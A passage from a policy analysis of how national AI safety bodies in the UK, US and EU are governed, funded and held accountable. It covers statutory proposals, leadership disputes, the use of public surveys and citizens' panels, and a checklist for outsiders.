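The table compares the two national bodies with the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and with the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces Britain's official economic forecasts. The OBR does not work on AI, but like a safety body, it gives ministers technical findings without deciding policy. A statute protects the OBR's independence.

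| | Unit in a ministry (UK institute) | Centre in a standards agency (US centre) | Body set up by statute (OBR) | Regulator (EU AI Office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The Cabinet Office, under ministers | The Commerce Department, though the White House can intervene | The Chancellor, with the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee | The European Commission |
| Who sets the budget? | The Treasury and the Cabinet Office, within totals that Parliament approves | Congress, with some extra money from a federal fund | The Treasury | The European Parliament and EU governments set the EU budget, and the Commission allocates the Office's share |
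| Who can redirect the work? | Ministers | The commerce secretary and the president | Parliament, by changing the law | The Commission, within the duties in the AI Act |
| Who can demand answers? | Ministers and MPs' committees | The Commerce Department and Congress | The Treasury Committee | The European Parliament, EU auditors and the courts |

A unit inside a ministry is the easiest kind of body to create and to redirect. When Kyle told the UK Parliament "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", he didn't need its vote. Members of Parliament can question the institute's officials, but under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers. Ministers also have discretion over the institute's funding. 10 Downing Street said the autumn Budget put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools,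 hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to the institute.

The advantage of this form is influence. Transformer reports that Jade Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that the institute feeds its findings into several regulatory regimes. A minister is more likely to act on a warning from an adviser he sees every week, but that adviser may find it awkward to contradict him in public.

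In theory, a standards agency should put some distance between testers and politicians, because industry relies on its technical neutrality. But no statute sets out the US centre's duties, so a commerce secretary can rewrite them. Its funding is also makeshift. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, with the usual $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

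The Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with safety, so some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. Each has expertise, but also conflicts of its own. The Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department buys their models.

The Chancellor can't appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair without the Treasury Committee's consent. But in September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. The law protected the forecasters' judgement but let the government decide when to ask for it. After the financial turmoil that followed, Parliament passed a law in 2024 requiring the OBR to assess any major tax or spending plan, whether or not the Treasury asks. An AI safety statute should likewise let the body start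 an evaluation and publish it without waiting for a minister's request.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers over developers, including the right to demand access and seek fines, but it isn't independent of politicians. It is part of the European Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. The AI Act gives the Commission legal duties that limit its freedom, developers can challenge its fines in court, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model. But the Commission could still be slow to open cases if it wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Making a safety body a regulator therefore doesn't protect it from political pressure, and may increase that pressure, because its decisions cost companies more.

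### British proposals for a statutory basis

Ministers have been promising to change the UK institute's legal form since 2024. Kyle told technology executives that an AI bill would turn the institute into an "arm's length government body" (Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). The campaign group ControlAI later pointed out that the government had repeated the promise of a statutory body in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. ControlAI wanted to go further and make the institute a regulator with power to enforce safety standards.

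On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for an AI bill in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found the existing law "patchy and confused" and wanted a new regulator with strong sanctions. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* summarises the proposals, under which the regulator could test AI systems, block dangerous ones and order remedies for individuals who couldn't afford to go to court. The committee also wanted to put the institute on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it.

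The Commons committee agreed in its report two months later that legislation and a regulator were needed, and insisted that the regulator be separate from the institute. The regulator would have the power to pause dangerous training, delay a release or suspend a service.

The human rights committee's plan would do more for a person whom biased software has rejected for a job, because it gives her somewhere to complain. But it would also divide the few qualified AI testers between two bodies. The Commons plan avoids this by leaving the testing to the institute, and it separates the testers from the enforcers, which should help keep developers candid. Parliament could combine the two plans by making the regulator handle individual complaints and ask the institute for any advanced tests it needs.

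Some regulators and lawyers doubt the need for a single new authority. The privacy regulator told the human rights committee that the problems in its field were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". At least 13 British regulators already deal with AI, and those that gave evidence in February wanted more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one body might not understand both hospitals and law firms. These are good reasons to leave the everyday uses of AI to specialist regulators. They are much weaker reasons to oppose a law for frontier models, since no existing regulator can make a developer submit a frontier model for testing.

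By early December 2026 the government had not committed to any of this. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said "We will legislate wherever necessary", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power and no timetable. The government's response to the human rights committee was due by 14 November, and Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the date passed "with no commitments". When Burnham spoke about AI on 30 November, his office promised in its announcement to pass a cybersecurity bill but did not mention one on frontier AI.

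Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, has introduced his own bill to ban superintelligent AI. Parliament listed it for debate on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted it would make little progress without government support. Australian ministers went further on 10 November, when they proposed mandatory evaluations of frontier models and a regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An Australian parliamentary committee also recommended a permanent committee on AI, which would give legislators time to learn the subject.

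A British statute should require developers to hand over models for testing, which would strengthen the institute against the companies. To protect the institute from ministers, it should also fix the director's term, require a parliamentary committee's consent to a dismissal, set the budget for several years at a time and include a duty to publish. Without these protections, a minister could still replace the director or suppress a report.

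### The leadership of the American centre

The American centre shows what can happen without such protection. Transformer reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April 2026 and that the White House removed him after four days. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) also says the director lost his job within days. The reason is less certain. Transformer mentions the administration's hostility to Anthropic as a partial explanation but doesn't say who gave it.

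Since Burns' successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. An acting director can run a testing programme, but one with another full-time job and no fixed term is badly placed to resist pressure from superiors.

The most serious allegation, which the Associated Press reported on 8 November, is that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former officials, who withheld their names to protect current staff from repercussions. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. An earlier report that three senior officials were moving to the White House is consistent with the story but doesn't confirm it.

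Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. They cited no example, but an informal arrangement would make such changes hard to discover. If a tester dropped a finding after a telephone call from the White House, the Commerce Department could truthfully say it had given no such order. Congress would not know whom to question. Journalists might not get the records, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers.

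Others see the White House connection as an opportunity, and told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the argument about prominence. A centre doesn't protect the public if nobody consults it, even though it is then safe from interference. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary.

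The UK institute is also close to its head of government, and has benefited from that closeness. The difference is that the Cabinet Office announced the transfer, the institute has a named director, and it still publishes. An open reporting line to the White House, with written instructions and the same duty to publish, would be much less worrying than an informal one.

The argument about money is weaker because Congress sets the centre's budget. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They may not want to pay for a centre they regard as an arm of Trump's White House. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that they fund it through the spending bills that keep the government running, which are hard for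 a president to veto.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* notes that members of both parties have introduced bills to establish the centre in law. One, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it. A broader draft would authorise $100 million. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

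A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the director. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who looks for waste and abuse inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who had sued. Congress should still require notice and reasons because they make a dismissal more embarrassing, though that may not deter a determined president.

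### What surveys can tell a safety body

Elections give voters very little control over a body like this, since almost nobody chooses a government for its AI testing policy. Politicians therefore like to claim that the public is on their side. Kyle did so when he renamed the institute, but he cited no survey, although good ones exist.

Wiblin says that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He doesn't name a pollster, but the figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a large survey the same year with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

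| Survey | Sample and date | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 American adults, April–May 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% would keep the rules |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | 3,513 UK residents, autumn 2024 | How important is it that government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that risks serious harm? | 88% said it was important |
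| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | The same | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% chose laws and regulation |

The results are consistent with the later Quinnipiac poll on AI guardrails. They are also good evidence that a government that refuses to regulate AI can't claim to be following public opinion. But the American question mentions data security as well as AI safety, so some people may have been thinking mainly about data security. No question in either survey named a state AI safety body, and most people have probably never heard of one. Gallup also found more support for safety tests by independent experts than by the government, which should concern a government body that runs such tests.

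Some widely quoted figures deserve less trust. Wiblin also says 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, again without naming a pollster. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in November. A voter angry about a data centre's effect on her electricity bill could have given that answer without caring about AI safety.

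Even an accurate survey measures what people say they want, which may not be in their interests. They may not know about a danger, just as a job applicant can't object to software that she doesn't know has rejected her. People may also support a policy until they learn what they would have to give up for it. Gallup told respondents that rules might slow AI down, but not whether this meant waiting three months for a better search engine or five years for a cancer drug. Respondents may also answer as employees or investors, whereas Barry would want to know which interests they share as members of the public.

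Officials still should not assume that they know people's interests better than people do. If a survey result conflicts with the body's view, the director should find out why. People may lack a fact that the body could publish, or they may know something about their own lives that the testers missed.

Surveys also measure the views of small groups poorly. The medical fault in Project B affected 2% of the population. A survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 of those affected, and the margin of error on their answers would be about 22 percentage points. A body that wants to know what they think has to recruit them specifically.

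A safety body can use surveys to learn which harms people worry about, whether they understand its warnings and how much delay they would accept for a safer product. It should ask in concrete terms what people would give up, and give half the sample a different wording to see whether the answers change. It can't learn from a survey how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, because the public doesn't know.

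### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel gives people time to learn about a subject before they give their views. In autumn 2023, Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought together eleven people for the People's Panel on AI. They attended public events around the Bletchley summit, questioned experts and then agreed on recommendations, though ministers had no duty to respond to them. The panel asked for a system of AI governance centred on citizens, an international body that included members of the public, and training for people whose work AI would change.

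A panel of eleven people can explain what worries them and why, but it can't show how common their views are. If six of them back a proposal, support in the whole population could plausibly range from about a quarter to four-fifths. Larger panels narrow that range. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it chose 60 residents by lot to discuss AI over three weekends. A panel of any size still depends on its organisers, who choose the experts and write the briefing papers. If most of the speakers come from AI developers, the panel may learn to see the subject as developers do.

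Hannah Perry of the think tank Demos wants any British AI regulation to include a "deliberative platform" through which ordinary people can influence digital rights, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*. For a safety body, this could be a panel of 50 residents that meets every year and ranks the harms it wants the body to study. The panel should hear from people whom AI has harmed as well as from engineers. The director would have to reply in writing within 60 days and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The panel should have no say over test results, because their accuracy doesn't depend on public opinion.

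### A checklist for outsiders

Journalists, members of parliament and campaigners can check much of this from public records, and they should insist on specific answers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a satisfactory answer about control over AI needs a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. "The director published this report on 3 March, although the minister objected" would pass this test, but "The director is free to publish" would not.

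If a document in the table does not exist for a particular body, an outsider can request the same information under freedom of information law and publish any refusal, with the reason officials gave.

| Question | Document that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What does the body mean by the public interest, and whose interests count? | The founding act or published mandate |
| Who appointed the head, for how long, and who can dismiss them on what grounds? | The founding act and the appointment letter |
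| How long has the body gone without a permanent head? | Official appointment and resignation notices |
| Who set the budget, and did it fall after an unwelcome finding? | Government budget papers, the body's annual accounts and the dates of its reports |
| Has a minister ordered the body to start, delay or drop any work? | Published directions and ministerial statements |
| How much money goes to harms that companies neglect or that have no hostile actor behind them? | The research plan and the list of grants |
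| Which models did developers withhold or supply too late to test properly? | Access agreements and a log of requests and refusals |
| Which staff have worked for a developer or own shares in one? | The register of interests |
| Did developers' comments make reports milder? | Outside reviewers' comparison of drafts with final versions |
| Has the body criticised a product that its own government uses or promotes? | Published evaluations and the government's register of contracts |
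| How many findings are officials withholding past their deadline? | The quarterly count of withheld findings |
| When did legislators last question the head, and did the government answer their report on time? | Committee transcripts and government responses |
| Has a complaint or a citizens' panel ever changed the body's priorities? | The complaints log, the panel's reports and the director's replies |
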